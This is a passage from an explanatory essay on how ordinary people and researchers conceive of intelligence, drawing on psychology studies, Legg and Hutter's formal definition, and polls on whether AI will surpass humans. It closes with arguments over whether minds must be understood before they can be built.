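# Lay conceptions of intelligence and how they shape expectations of AI progress

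## What ordinary people and researchers mean by intelligence

A lay conception of intelligence is the idea of it held by people without special training in psychology, philosophy or computing, even if they can't put it into words. Some people think no one can explain intelligence, and some think only living creatures can have it. Such ideas influence which tasks people expect to be hard or impossible for machines, and how fast they expect artificial intelligence (AI) to improve. The Yale psychologist Robert Sternberg spent decades asking people what they mean by the word. Sternberg (2012) wrote in *The Concept of intelligence* that in one sense everyone knows what intelligence is, and in another no one does.

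Sternberg (1985), in *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom*, called lay conceptions "implicit theories". Scientists build explicit theories from data on how people perform mental tasks, whereas implicit theories already exist in people's minds and researchers try to discover them.

Researchers can find out what people mean by intelligence in a few ways, each with its own distortion. They can ask an open question and sort the answers into themes. People then answer in their own words, but they mention what comes to mind first and leave out what they take for granted. In a rating task, people mark how typical each behaviour on a list is of an intelligent person, say from 1 to 9. This covers more ground, but nobody can rate a behaviour the researcher left off the list. A poll puts a fixed question to a large sample, ideally one that represents a whole population. It gives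 the best estimate of how common a belief is, but everyone has to answer in the pollster's wording.

### What people list

In 1981, Sternberg, Barbara Conway, Jerry Ketron and Morty Bernstein published one of the earliest studies of lay conceptions of intelligence. *People's Conceptions of Intelligence* (Sternberg, 1980), a technical report on the work, describes three experiments. The team first asked people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains to list behaviours typical of intelligence, academic intelligence, everyday intelligence or unintelligence. Experts and laypeople then rated the behaviours, and the laypeople also took an IQ test. Finally, laypeople read sketches of fictitious people and judged how intelligent each one was.

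The researchers ran the ratings through factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike. The lay ratings fell into three groups: practical problem-solving, such as reasoning logically and seeing all sides of a problem; verbal ability, such as speaking clearly and conversing well; and social competence, such as accepting others for what they are, admitting mistakes and showing interest in the world at large. Experts' ratings formed much the same groups. People also used these ideas when they judged themselves and others, and those whose self-descriptions came closest to the ideal tended to score higher on the IQ test.

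All of those questions were about an intelligent *person*. The psychologist Ulric Neisser had suggested in 1979 that people judge intelligence by resemblance to an imagined ideal person, and Sternberg read the results as support for that view. If so, people would tend to rate a machine as less intelligent because it is unlike that person in other ways, even if it solves problems well. This is an inference, because the studies did not ask about machines.

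Ordinary people also seem to associate intelligence more with good judgment than with originality. When Sternberg had 30 residents of New Haven rate how typical 156 behaviours were of an ideally intelligent, creative or wise person, their ratings for intelligence and wisdom were more closely related to each other than either was to their ratings for creativity. Professors of art, business and physics showed the same pattern, but philosophy professors did not.

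These conceptions vary across cultures. Sternberg and Kaufman (1998), in *Human Abilities*, reviewed studies from several continents and found that people in some places give much more weight to the social side of intelligence. Chewa adults in Zambia stressed cooperativeness and obedience. The Zimbabwean word for intelligence, *ngware*, refers to prudence and caution, especially in dealing with other people. In San Jose, California, Latino parents put more weight on social competence than Anglo or Asian parents did. The review also reported a suggestion that Western cultures prize a "technological" kind of intelligence, which would help explain why people there call some bombs smart.

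In a more recent study, *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory*, Coane, Cipollini and colleagues (2023) used open questions to ask 402 people what "being intelligent", "knowing" and "remembering" meant to them. The participants were young Americans with at least a high-school education, recruited online in April and September 2020, before ChatGPT was released. Two coders read each answer and noted its themes.

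When participants in *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* explained what it means to be intelligent, they mentioned knowledge most often (49%). Some described several kinds or components of intelligence (30%) or mentioned mastery or deep understanding (29%), but only 6% mentioned creativity. One typical answer was "Being able to learn and retain knowledge with minimal effort." Most described knowing as having information (73%), often with mastery of it (35%), and they described remembering as recalling a particular event (38%) or something they had learned. But at most 1% mentioned intelligence when explaining knowing or remembering.

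Coane and colleagues sum up the lay view as "Knowledge Plus", which means having knowledge and using it to solve problems and learn more. They think experts give stored knowledge less weight than laypeople do, but they did not survey any experts and call the comparison tentative. None of the themes they coded, some of which they drew from the answers, concerns consciousness or feeling. People mostly define human intelligence by what a person can do.

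### A definition for any kind of agent

In 1921 a psychologist proposed that intelligence is the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge one has, which is close to what many of those young Americans wrote. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter asked whether this would make a library intelligent, and answered that knowledge counts only when an agent can put it to use. Legg and Hutter, who later became senior researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, wanted a definition that would suit a human, a dog, a fly or a computer program. They collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what those had in common, and settled on this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

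To turn this into mathematics they set up a simple exchange. The agent sends actions to an environment, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, a number that tells the agent how well it is doing. In their example game the player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar when the guess is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, which is correct half the time. If the coins lean heavily towards heads, an agent that keeps count will notice and switch to two. Legg and Hutter argue that almost any game, puzzle or test fits this mould. An agent's score is then

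$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi$$

where π is the agent and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description therefore carries a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit description about one in a million. A program that plays superb chess and does nothing else collects reward in a sliver of these environments and scores low. An agent that learns fairly well almost anywhere scores high.

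Nobody can calculate this score exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. Legg and Hutter suggest computable substitutes that also take running time into account. They justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) notes that the sum assumes success in very different environments can be measured on a single scale. Someone who thinks ants and people are simply good at different things will not accept the total.

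Even so, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still draws inspiration from the formula to describe artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means human-level AI. It treats intelligence as a continuum, so it needs no exact threshold, which is useful given the 2026 dispute over whether AI already has general intelligence.

The formula ignores what goes on inside the agent, which bothers many people. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table. The machine seems to have no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter accept that they would have to call such a machine intelligent if it succeeded across a huge range of environments, however it did so. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Pei Wang, who instead defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt while short of knowledge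 and resources. Block's machine would not meet that definition, because it is never short of either.

### What researchers count, and what chatbots lack

Since late 2022, the AI that people most often have in mind has been a chatbot that runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might follow. A training procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly to make the word that does follow more likely. Over trillions of words, the network learns grammar, facts, translation and a good deal of programming, because all of these help to predict text. Developers then train it further by showing it examples of good answers, reinforcing replies that people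 prefer, and setting it problems whose solutions a computer can check. Engineers choose the data and write the training procedure, but they don't write rules for French verbs or for fixing a broken program. The model learns to do these things in training, and its makers often discover what it can do only by testing it.

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, asked 303 researchers which criteria matter for their use of the word "intelligence" and which ones current language models lack. Most respondents were academics, in fields from language technology and machine learning to neuroscience. These are some of the criteria, with the share of respondents who ticked each one:

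| Criterion | Matters for intelligence | Language models lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization (handling new kinds of data and situations) | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability (coping with new environments or tasks) | 83% | 55% |
| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem-solving in a familiar field | 74% | 32% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
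| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment (being in a physical environment) | 23% | 53% |

Most of the gap between researchers (56%) and ordinary people (6%) on creativity probably comes from the method, since the researchers only had to tick a box, while the ordinary people had to think of the item unprompted. The order of the items is a better guide to how the groups differ. Researchers put dealing with the unfamiliar first, which lines up fairly well with Legg and Hutter's wide range of environments, while the young Americans put knowledge first.

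The right-hand column may not be fully reliable. A chatbot has no body, yet 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment as something it lacks, so some of them must have skipped boxes or read the question differently.

In a survey by Højer and colleagues, only 29% of respondents agreed that current AI systems were intelligent, and 40% thought future systems of a similar kind would be. Students were much more likely to agree (56%) than senior researchers (about 23%). Asked to pick the intelligent entities from a list, nearly all respondents picked humans, and language-model chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas, although ants cannot follow an argument or explain a joke. Perhaps respondents gave a lot of weight to coping with the physical world, or perhaps something not on the list, such as being alive, influenced their answers. The survey ran from November 2024 to January 2025, so its answers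 about "current" systems do not cover those of late 2026, which are far more capable.

### Four notions in one word

About a third of these researchers counted consciousness as part of intelligence, so laypeople are not the only ones who link the two. To avoid this problem, one respondent answered for "weak intelligence", which requires abstract reasoning but not consciousness. In everyday speech, the word "intelligence" covers at least four things, and it is possible to have some without the others.

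Legg and Hutter measure problem-solving ability, meaning success at varied and unfamiliar tasks, judged by results. Understanding is harder to define. It can mean the ability to apply an idea, as when a student who understands fractions can solve a new type of problem, or it can mean the inner sense of seeing the point. Consciousness is having subjective experiences. A fourth quality is having aims of one's own rather than aims set by someone else.

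Legg and Hutter argue that if understanding measurably affects how well an agent performs, their score already captures it, and otherwise it is irrelevant to their project of building capable machines. They apply the same reasoning to consciousness and emotion, without denying that either exists. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues more bluntly that the objection from felt experience confuses intelligence with consciousness. Someone who thinks intelligence is partly a matter of experience will reply that this only follows from the chosen definition, and no experiment can settle which definition to choose. But whether a machine is intelligent and whether it is conscious are still different questions, and evidence on one is not automatically evidence on the other.

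A pocket calculator beats any human at long division, a skill that intelligence tests once treated as a mark of a good mind, but it can do almost nothing else. It fails the performance test because its abilities are too narrow. That is enough to explain why it is not intelligent, although people often cite its lack of feelings.

An octopus would do badly on an IQ test, but it can work out how to open a jar to reach the crab inside. It understands the jar in a practical way, without words. It also has aims of its own, since it looks for food and shelter without being told to. Many biologists suspect that it feels pain, though it cannot report what it feels.

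Sleepwalkers show that fairly complicated behaviour can go on with little consciousness. They can get out of bed, unlock a door and sometimes prepare food with much reduced awareness, and they usually remember nothing in the morning. This evidence is limited, because sleepwalkers mostly follow well-practised routines and cope badly with surprises, and some recall dreamlike scraps afterwards. It does not show that anyone could solve a new problem in that state. A sleepwalker also seems to have aims, such as getting something from the kitchen, but the waking person may not share them.

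People disagree about whether chatbots are intelligent, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing problem-solving, understanding, consciousness and having aims. A chatbot solves problems well across a very wide range of subjects, including questions no one has asked it before. It can also explain an idea, apply it to a new example and correct a mistake, which is most of what a teacher would look for to judge whether a pupil understands. Whether it is conscious is a separate question, and its fluent talk about feelings is weak evidence that it is, since it learned to talk from people who have feelings. Its aims come mostly from the user's request and the training its developers gave it. A person can consistently hold that a chatbot is intelligent, understands in the practical sense, feels nothing and wants nothing.

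## How many people think machines cannot match human intelligence

In a 1963 survey published in 1970, Robert S. Lee asked Americans how far they agreed with a list of statements about the "electronic computer". Noble and O'Connor (1986), in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage*, report his main finding that people had two separate images of the computer. One was of a "beneficial tool" for human purposes, and the other was of a more or less independent "awesome thinking machine".

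Lee found that the two images were independent. A person's opinion of how useful computers were barely predicted whether that person also saw them as having minds of their own. Someone could regard the computer as a better adding machine and also find it uncanny, and polls sixty years later show the same kind of mixture.

P. R. Morrison's *A survey of attitudes toward computers* (1983) later repeated the survey with students in Australia and found a gloomier mood, with much concern about lost jobs, dehumanization and the control that computers might have over people's lives. In 1984 Noble and O'Connor reused some of the old statements in a questionnaire for people trying out a university library's new computer catalogue. The 271 respondents mostly disagreed that "Computers have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter", and they disagreed about as strongly that computers make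 important decisions better than people. Opinions of computers in general varied widely, yet 95.6% accepted the catalogue. Library users willing to fill in a form were not representative of the public, but the result suggests that people's opinions of "computers" may not match their opinions of a particular computer they are using.

Lee and the Australian researchers studied which opinions go together. Their results don't show how many people think a machine could never be as intelligent as a person. Finding that out requires asking people directly.

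### The share who answer "never"

The British polling firm YouGov asks adults in Britain and the United States twice a year which of several statements about robots they agree with most. They can answer that most robots already have "higher levels of intelligence" than people, that robots will reach such levels in the future, that robots never will, that they agree with none of the statements, or that they don't know. Each survey covers about 2,000 adults in Britain and a little over 1,000 in the United States. The American series has eleven waves, from January 2021 to the end of December 2025. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that this survey is one of the few sources of comparable opinion data on AI over many years.

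About one in five people in Britain say robots will never overtake people in intelligence. TruePublica's *How intelligent do Brits think robots are* (October 2023) gives 19% for "never", 50% for "in the future" and 18% for "don't know". In an undated YouGov article on a British survey, 20% said never, 21% said robots had already overtaken people and 38% said they would in time. The article's examples of clever machines are Alexa, robot vacuum cleaners and self-checkouts, so it probably predates ChatGPT. If so, the "never" share barely changed after chatbots arrived. The one-point difference is within sampling error, which is about two points for a figure near 20% with 2,000 respondents. The two surveys may not be strictly comparable, though. The 2023 figures leave only 13% for "already" and "none of these" together, and it would be odd if fewer people thought machines had overtaken us a year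 after ChatGPT came out than before it.

In the undated survey, 26% of people over 55 said robots would never match human intelligence, compared with 12% of those aged 18 to 24. In the youngest group, 48% thought robots would do so in the future, and 26% thought they already had.

The same respondents were much more doubtful about feelings. Asked whether robots could develop emotional capacities advanced enough to form relationships with humans, 45% said never, more than twice the share who ruled out higher intelligence. Only 6% thought robots already had such capacities. Even among 18 to 24-year-olds, 35% said never. Plenty of people therefore seem to think a machine could be more intelligent than they are but could not be a friend. This is close to the distinction between problem-solving and consciousness, but not quite the same, because a person might think a machine could feel something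 and still be unable to form a relationship.

The tracker has two weaknesses as a measure of how many people think machines cannot match human intelligence. One is the phrase "higher levels". Someone who thinks machines will eventually match human intelligence but never exceed it has to choose "never" or "none of these". The other is the word "robots". When YouGov gave people in Britain a list of technologies and asked which were robots, 61% picked things like driverless cars and automated vacuum cleaners, 49% picked companions such as Alexa or Siri, and 22% picked self-checkouts and cash machines. Another 18% picked nothing on the list. Someone who takes "robot" to mean a vacuum cleaner is answering a different question from someone who takes it to mean a chatbot.

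In March 2025, YouGov asked 1,132 American citizens how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people (YouGov, 2025). Nine percent said it was not at all likely and 15% said not very likely, while 22% called it somewhat likely and 25% very likely. Another 13% said it had already happened, and 17% were unsure.

In total, about a quarter (24%) thought it unlikely that machines would match human intelligence, close to the fifth of British respondents, but only 9% ruled it out almost completely. A list of statements with a flat "never" option groups people who merely doubt it with people who are certain it won't happen, while a graded scale separates them.

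### Why another poll found 61%

In October 2025 YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo and got a result that seems to contradict all this. Respondents said how likely it was that each of five predictions about AI would come true at some point in the future. These are the results from Yahoo/YouGov (2025):

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
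| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
| AI will become advanced enough to help solve problems like cancer and climate change | 15% | 60% |
| AI will become so advanced that humans can't control it | 25% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

The top row could be read as showing that three in five Americans think AI will never surpass humans, and the March poll as showing that three in five think it will or already has (13% + 25% + 22% = 60%). Opinion is unlikely to have reversed in the seven months between the polls, a period in which AI systems got a lot better.

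Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Since 61% and 64% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of respondents must have said both that AI will probably never surpass human intelligence and that it will probably do any intellectual task a human can. Those two views can be consistent, because AI could match human intelligence without surpassing it. It is harder to reconcile the answers of the roughly 24% or more who expected AI never to surpass human intelligence but also to become so "intellectually advanced" that nobody could control it. At least 14% thought AI would never surpass human intelligence but would destroy humanity.

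A majority of respondents rated every prediction in the table as likely, both the optimistic and the catastrophic ones. This pattern would be expected from acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with whatever statement they are given, especially when they have no firm opinion. "How likely is it that X?" invites agreement less strongly than "Do you agree that X?", but someone who has never thought about X can still choose "somewhat likely", which was the most common answer for all five predictions.

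The wording of the first prediction probably made this worse because it combines two claims. Nearly everyone can agree that AI will continue to improve, and that agreement may carry over to the claim that AI will never surpass human intelligence. The prediction also sounds like a sensible middle position between hype and dismissal.

The published results for these predictions have no "not sure" column, which may also explain some of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because if everyone who was not sure in March had joined the doubters, the doubters' share would have been 41%, 20 points short of 61%.

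Pollsters can measure the effect of a question's wording by giving different versions to random halves of a sample. YouGov did this elsewhere in the same Yahoo poll, when it asked about demolishing the East Wing of the White House to make way for a ballroom. Only one half saw a quotation from President Trump praising the project. Disapproval was 57% without the quotation and 59% with it, so the quotation made no real difference, probably because most people had made up their minds. YouGov did not split the sample for the AI predictions. The comparison between March and October is rougher evidence because the two polls also had different samples and answer options. Still, the 37-point gap between the shares of doubters in March and October is too large to be explained by differences between the samples.

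The most useful number in the top row is probably the 22% who called "never surpass" very likely, because people who are only going along with a statement have less reason to choose the strongest answer. That figure is again about a fifth, close to the British result, although the match may be luck.

### How people rate AI against the average person

Someone who thinks AI is less intelligent than people now may still expect it to surpass them, and someone who thinks it already beats most people may expect it never to come close to the best. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens how AI's current ability to think compares with the average person's. A third (33%) said it was better, 29% said worse, and 25% said about the same. The margin of error was four points, so respondents were about evenly split between better and worse, but 58% thought AI was at least equal to the average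 person.

Their opinion depended a lot on the kind of thinking. For questions that need factual knowledge, 44% said AI was better than humans and 18% said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33% said it was better and 28% said it was worse. Creativity was the only area where more people favored humans (37%) than AI (25%). In a spring poll by YouGov (2026), 52% of Americans had little or no trust in AI to create original ideas, and 38% had a fair amount or a great deal. When young Americans defined intelligence in their own words, they mentioned knowledge far more often than creativity. The public therefore rates AI highest on knowledge, the quality people mention most when they define human intelligence, which may be one reason so few say flatly that a machine could never be intelligent.

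YouGov also asked people to compare AI with particular kinds of people. AI came out one point ahead of the average college professor and two points ahead of the average computer programmer, both effectively ties in a poll this size. It led the average high school student by 27 points and the average toddler by 45.

If the share of Americans saying AI thinks better than a toddler was 45 points higher than the share saying it thinks worse, then at most about 73% can have said "better". At least a quarter did not say so in the summer of 2026, when anyone with a phone could have a chatbot explain a tax form. Some of them were no doubt unsure. But some may have meant by "thinking" something that a two-year-old plainly has and a program may lack, such as awareness of its surroundings or desires. If so, they were not rating AI's ability to solve problems.

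Other answers had more to do with the people being compared than with AI. AI came out ahead of Democrats by 13 points and Republicans by 15, but ahead of the average person by only 4. Each party's supporters were much more likely to rate AI above the other party's supporters than above their own. Similarly, 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one of 14 options to come out ahead of AI. The options included "you", so more Americans said AI thinks better than they do than said it thinks worse.

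Americans who use AI a lot were more likely than those who rarely or never use it to say that it beats humans on facts, complex reasoning and creativity. YouGov's article doesn't give the size of the difference. Experience with AI may correct people's doubts, but people who already think AI is good also have more reason to use it, and a single poll can't separate the two explanations. Republicans were more likely than Democrats both to use AI and to rate it above most of the people on the list, so politics may also explain part of the gap.

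Older people may be more doubtful partly because they use AI less. In the March 2025 poll, 43% of Americans aged 65 or over said they never used AI tools, compared with 18% of those under 30. That can't be the whole explanation if the British survey that found the age gap came before ChatGPT, because hardly anyone of any age had talked to a capable machine by then. Older people have also had more years to get used to computers that did only routine jobs.

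### Who says never, and why

Roughly a fifth of adults in Britain, and up to a quarter in the United States, doubt that machines will ever be more intelligent than people. Fewer than half of the American doubters rule it out completely. The doubters are older than average, at least in Britain, and probably use AI less, although the evidence on use comes from questions about what AI can do now. A much larger group, perhaps a majority of Americans, will agree that machines will never be more intelligent than people if a pollster suggests it.

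These figures don't show what respondents were picturing, and researchers who ask open questions get a wide spread of answers. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) reports two national surveys in the United States that asked people to define AI in their own words. Workers thinking about their jobs described efficiency and automation, while the general public, thinking about daily life, linked AI to a range of everyday technologies. The researchers judged both groups' ideas nuanced but limited, and people who trusted AI more tended to define it more positively. Someone who thinks of AI as software that speeds up invoicing or recommends films will naturally doubt that it could outthink a person, and may be right about that software.

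For *Reflection of Its Creators*, Jensen, Theofanos and colleagues (2024) interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups explained what AI is like using ideas about "humanness", the traits they thought set humans apart from other intelligent actors. The experts expressed their views a little differently, but the two groups' perceptions were similar. If people define a machine by what it lacks compared with a human, then whether they think it could match human intelligence depends partly on which traits they think only humans have. The 45 interviews can show that people reason this way, but not how many do.

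Survey respondents who answer "never" may hold any of several beliefs. Some may think that nobody will ever explain how the mind works, so nobody could build one. Others may think that only living things can have minds, that a computer can only follow its instructions, or that ChatGPT looks up its answers somewhere. Some may count feelings as part of intelligence. Others may expect machines to equal humans but not surpass them, or expect governments to stop the research first. These beliefs call for different replies. A demonstration of a chatbot's abilities might change the mind of someone who thinks it only looks things up, but it should have no effect on someone who thinks intelligence requires feeling.

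Some people who answer "never" may be expressing a wish. In *Computer as Rorschach*, the sociologist Sherry Turkle (1980) observed that people seemed to interpret computers as they would the inkblots in a Rorschach test. She described people who denied that an intelligent computer was possible and then added that nobody should allow it to happen. She thought they reacted this way because they had a stake in a clear line between the human and the artificial. Polls that offer only "already", "in the future" and "never" cannot record such an answer.

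## Why the mind seems impossible to explain, and whether that limits what can be built

Some people who say that machines will never match human intelligence may believe that nobody can explain the mind, and conclude that nobody can build one. In *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) studied the first belief by asking people which parts of the mind science could one day explain.

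### What people think science cannot explain

The two psychologists recruited 317 people online and showed them 46 mental abilities and experiences, such as reaching for objects, using language to communicate and falling in love. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that science could one day fully explain each one, and how uncomfortable that idea made them. Each participant then rated every item for one of six qualities. In the table below, a figure near −1 means the more an item had the quality, the less people thought science could explain it. A figure near 0 means the quality made no difference.

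| Quality of the ability or experience | Correlation with "science could one day fully explain it" |
|---|---|
| Involves a feeling that only the person having it can know | −0.67 |
| Is unique to humans | −0.51 |
| Is under a person's conscious control | −0.39 |
| Is a central part of a person's true self | −0.39 |
| Indicates abnormal functioning | +0.32 |
| Is complex | −0.06 |

People thought science would fail to explain the parts of the mind that nobody else can see, rather than the most complicated parts.

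Gottlieb and Lombrozo then ran three smaller studies to separate these qualities. With 218 new participants, the best predictor was privacy, meaning whether an outside observer "might be able to guess but can't truly know" that someone is having the experience. Whether the experience comes with a feeling added no predictive power once they controlled for privacy, but the two ratings were very closely correlated, so the ranking is a little uncertain. Another 122 people rated whether only humans have each ability and whether it is part of what makes humans exceptional. The second rating was a far better predictor. Parallel parking, for example, is unique to humans, but few people would say it makes us exceptional. A last group of 125 rated how common and how good each ability was, and neither rating predicted much.

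The final two studies doubled the list to 92 items and used the strongest predictors together. Among 317 people online, five ratings accounted for 78% of the variation between items in how explainable people thought they were. Higher ratings for private access, introspection, exceptionalism and conscious will each predicted that people would think an item less explainable. Among 299 Berkeley undergraduates, the five ratings accounted for 82% of the variation. These students had taken four psychology courses on average, but those who had taken more were no more likely to think that science could explain the mind.

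The percentages describe average ratings of items, so they don't show how well anyone could predict one person's opinion. On average, both groups leaned slightly toward thinking that science could explain the mind, with ratings of about 4.8 out of 7.

The items people thought science couldn't explain were almost exactly the ones they felt uneasy about science explaining (a correlation of 0.92). Some people who answered "science could not" may therefore have partly meant "science should not", a mixture Turkle also noticed in opinions about intelligent computers.

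The relevant question for intelligence is whether people think science can explain reasoning, memory and language. Gottlieb (2018) writes in her dissertation, *Can we explain the human mind and experience?*, that people generally put romantic love and religious belief beyond science, but not memory or motor control. Logical reasoning was also on the list, but it is harder to place from the predictors alone. Anyone can check another person's argument, so reasoning isn't private, which ought to make it seem explainable. But people reason on purpose and take pride in it as a human gift, which ought to make it seem less so. Language is similar. Love, faith and morality seem to strike people as the most mysterious, and the abilities that intelligence tests measure as only slightly so.

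Gottlieb opens the dissertation with a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson that shows why privacy matters so much to people. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. Then she walks out and sees a blue sky. Most people feel that she learns something new, so the physical facts seem to have left something out. Gottlieb warns that experiments on such intuitions don't reveal the limits of science. Even if Mary does learn something, she could have designed a machine that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones without leaving the room.

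### Two ways to misjudge the mind

In *Descartes' Baby* (2004), the psychologist Paul Bloom traced to early childhood the feeling that the mind cannot be explained. Babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. They also look longer when a hand that has been reaching for one toy reaches for a different one, as if they expected people to have aims. Bloom argued that babies think about objects and people in separate ways, and that humans therefore grow up as natural dualists, who see mind and body as two kinds of thing. To a dualist, a scientific account of the brain does not seem to explain the mind.

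Some of the best-known evidence comes from a puppet show by Jesse Bering and David Bjorklund, in which an alligator eats a mouse. Many children said that the dead mouse would never need to eat again but still loved its mother. H. Clark Barrett and colleagues (2021), in *Intuitive Dualism and Afterlife Beliefs*, asked similar questions in six populations, including several outside the West. People were again more likely to say that thoughts and wishes continue after death than that hunger and thirst do. But most people said, in most of their answers, that everything stops at death. Barrett and colleagues concluded that dualism comes easily to humans but is not their default way of thinking.

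Another objection is that dualism may not be a single belief. Gottlieb measured it with 32 questions and found five components, some of which a person can hold without the others. For example, someone might think that science can't explain love and still doubt that anything survives the body's death.

People also overestimate how well they understand things other than the mind. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zippers, flush toilets and cylinder locks. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked, the participants rated their understanding much lower. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was stronger for devices than for facts or procedures, and strongest for devices with many visible parts, probably because people mistake seeing the parts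 for knowing how they work.

The illusion of explanatory depth probably makes the mind seem more mysterious by comparison with machines. People who look at a lock wrongly feel that they understand how it works. They can't see the parts of a thought, so they don't get the same false sense of understanding about thinking. The gap between people's understanding of machines and of minds therefore seems wider than it is, since most people couldn't explain a lock either.

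### The argument from not understanding

The full argument runs like this:

1. Nobody understands intelligence.
2. People cannot build what they do not understand.
3. So machines will not be intelligent, or not for a long time.

Both experts and amateurs make versions of the argument that intelligence must be understood before it can be built. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition* quotes a February 2026 newspaper interview with the physicist and Nobel laureate Giorgio Parisi. He said that AI systems know less about the physical world than a mouse does, and that progress requires understanding the brain, because "too much of its functioning still escapes us." Parisi did not say that building intelligence first is impossible. *Don't expect AGI anytime soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closer to the full argument. One of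 its objections to early AGI is that language models come with no theory of how children learn language.

The philosopher Colin McGinn made the strongest case for the first premise in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind "closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never let it grasp that property, as a monkey's mind is closed to electrons. McGinn thought that some natural property of the brain produces consciousness, but that human minds are closed to it. He argued that people find experience but no brain when they look inward, and matter arranged in space but no experience when they look at a brain. A theory that starts from observations of the brain will only add more matter arranged in space.

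Daniel Dennett replied that the monkey is a bad comparison, because a monkey can't even ask about electrons and so isn't baffled by them. Humans can ask how the brain produces consciousness, and understanding the question gives them at least some reason to hope they could understand the answer. Physicists have also used mathematics to reach ideas that nobody can picture, such as curved space-time. These points don't settle the matter, because a short question can have an answer far too long for anyone to follow.

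McGinn's argument is about consciousness, and it gives no reason to think that people could never explain how someone plans a journey or learns a language. If he is right that a natural property of the brain produces consciousness, then something could have that property without anyone understanding it, as brains already do.

Cognitive scientists can explain some abilities in detail. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz recorded the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys that were given drops of juice. At first the cells fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in 1997 that the pattern fits an equation that AI researchers had already used to make programs learn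 from reward:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

Here *r* is the reward that has just arrived, *V*(*s*) is how much reward the animal expected from its previous situation, and *V*(*s′*) is how much it expects from its current one. The discount γ, a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The result, δ, is the surprise, which is positive when juice arrives unexpectedly, about zero when it arrives on schedule, and negative when expected juice doesn't arrive. Later work showed that dopamine does other things too, but this account still explains part of learning in mathematical detail.

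Pieces like this don't add up to a theory of the whole. *The New Associationism* (2026) says that no well-developed theory of the mechanisms of human learning exists. *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain behaviour mapping* (Ozkirli, 2025) argues that neuroscientists have found few robust links between brain measures and behaviour, and that the number of possibilities may make some of these links impossible to find. Patricia Rich and colleagues proved that working out someone's mental processes from their behaviour is, in general, beyond any practical method. *Intractability in Cognitive Science* (2025), a post on the blog Against Professional Philosophy, explains the proof through a fictional Dr Conjectura, who must find a description of the process that fits all the data and is no longer than a fixed length. Such results don't rule out that the problem is easy in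 the cases that come up.

The first premise is roughly true if it means that nobody could use a theory to write down how to make a mind. Expert doubts of this kind are also quite different from the lay sense of mystery. Ozkirli and Rich think the mind may be too complex to explain, but complexity was the one quality that made no difference to ordinary people.

### Building without understanding

Some founders of AI accepted a version of the second premise. Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman wrote in 1963 that researchers would explain the processes of human thought and then program computers to carry them out. They were optimistic because they expected researchers to find the explanations. Someone who agrees that explanation comes first, but doubts that researchers will find it, will be pessimistic about AI.

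People have often built things before they could fully explain them. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine was pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and James Watt patented a much better design in 1769. Sadi Carnot didn't publish his theory of how much work heat can do until 1824, and he still thought of heat as a kind of fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson worked out the laws of thermodynamics around 1850. Early engineers did know that steam leaves a vacuum when it condenses and that air then pushes the piston down, and Watt had measured how much heat it takes to boil water. But they lacked the general theory, which told later engineers how efficient an engine could be. With steam at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, an engine can turn at most about 21% of the heat into work, and Newcomen's turned about 1%.

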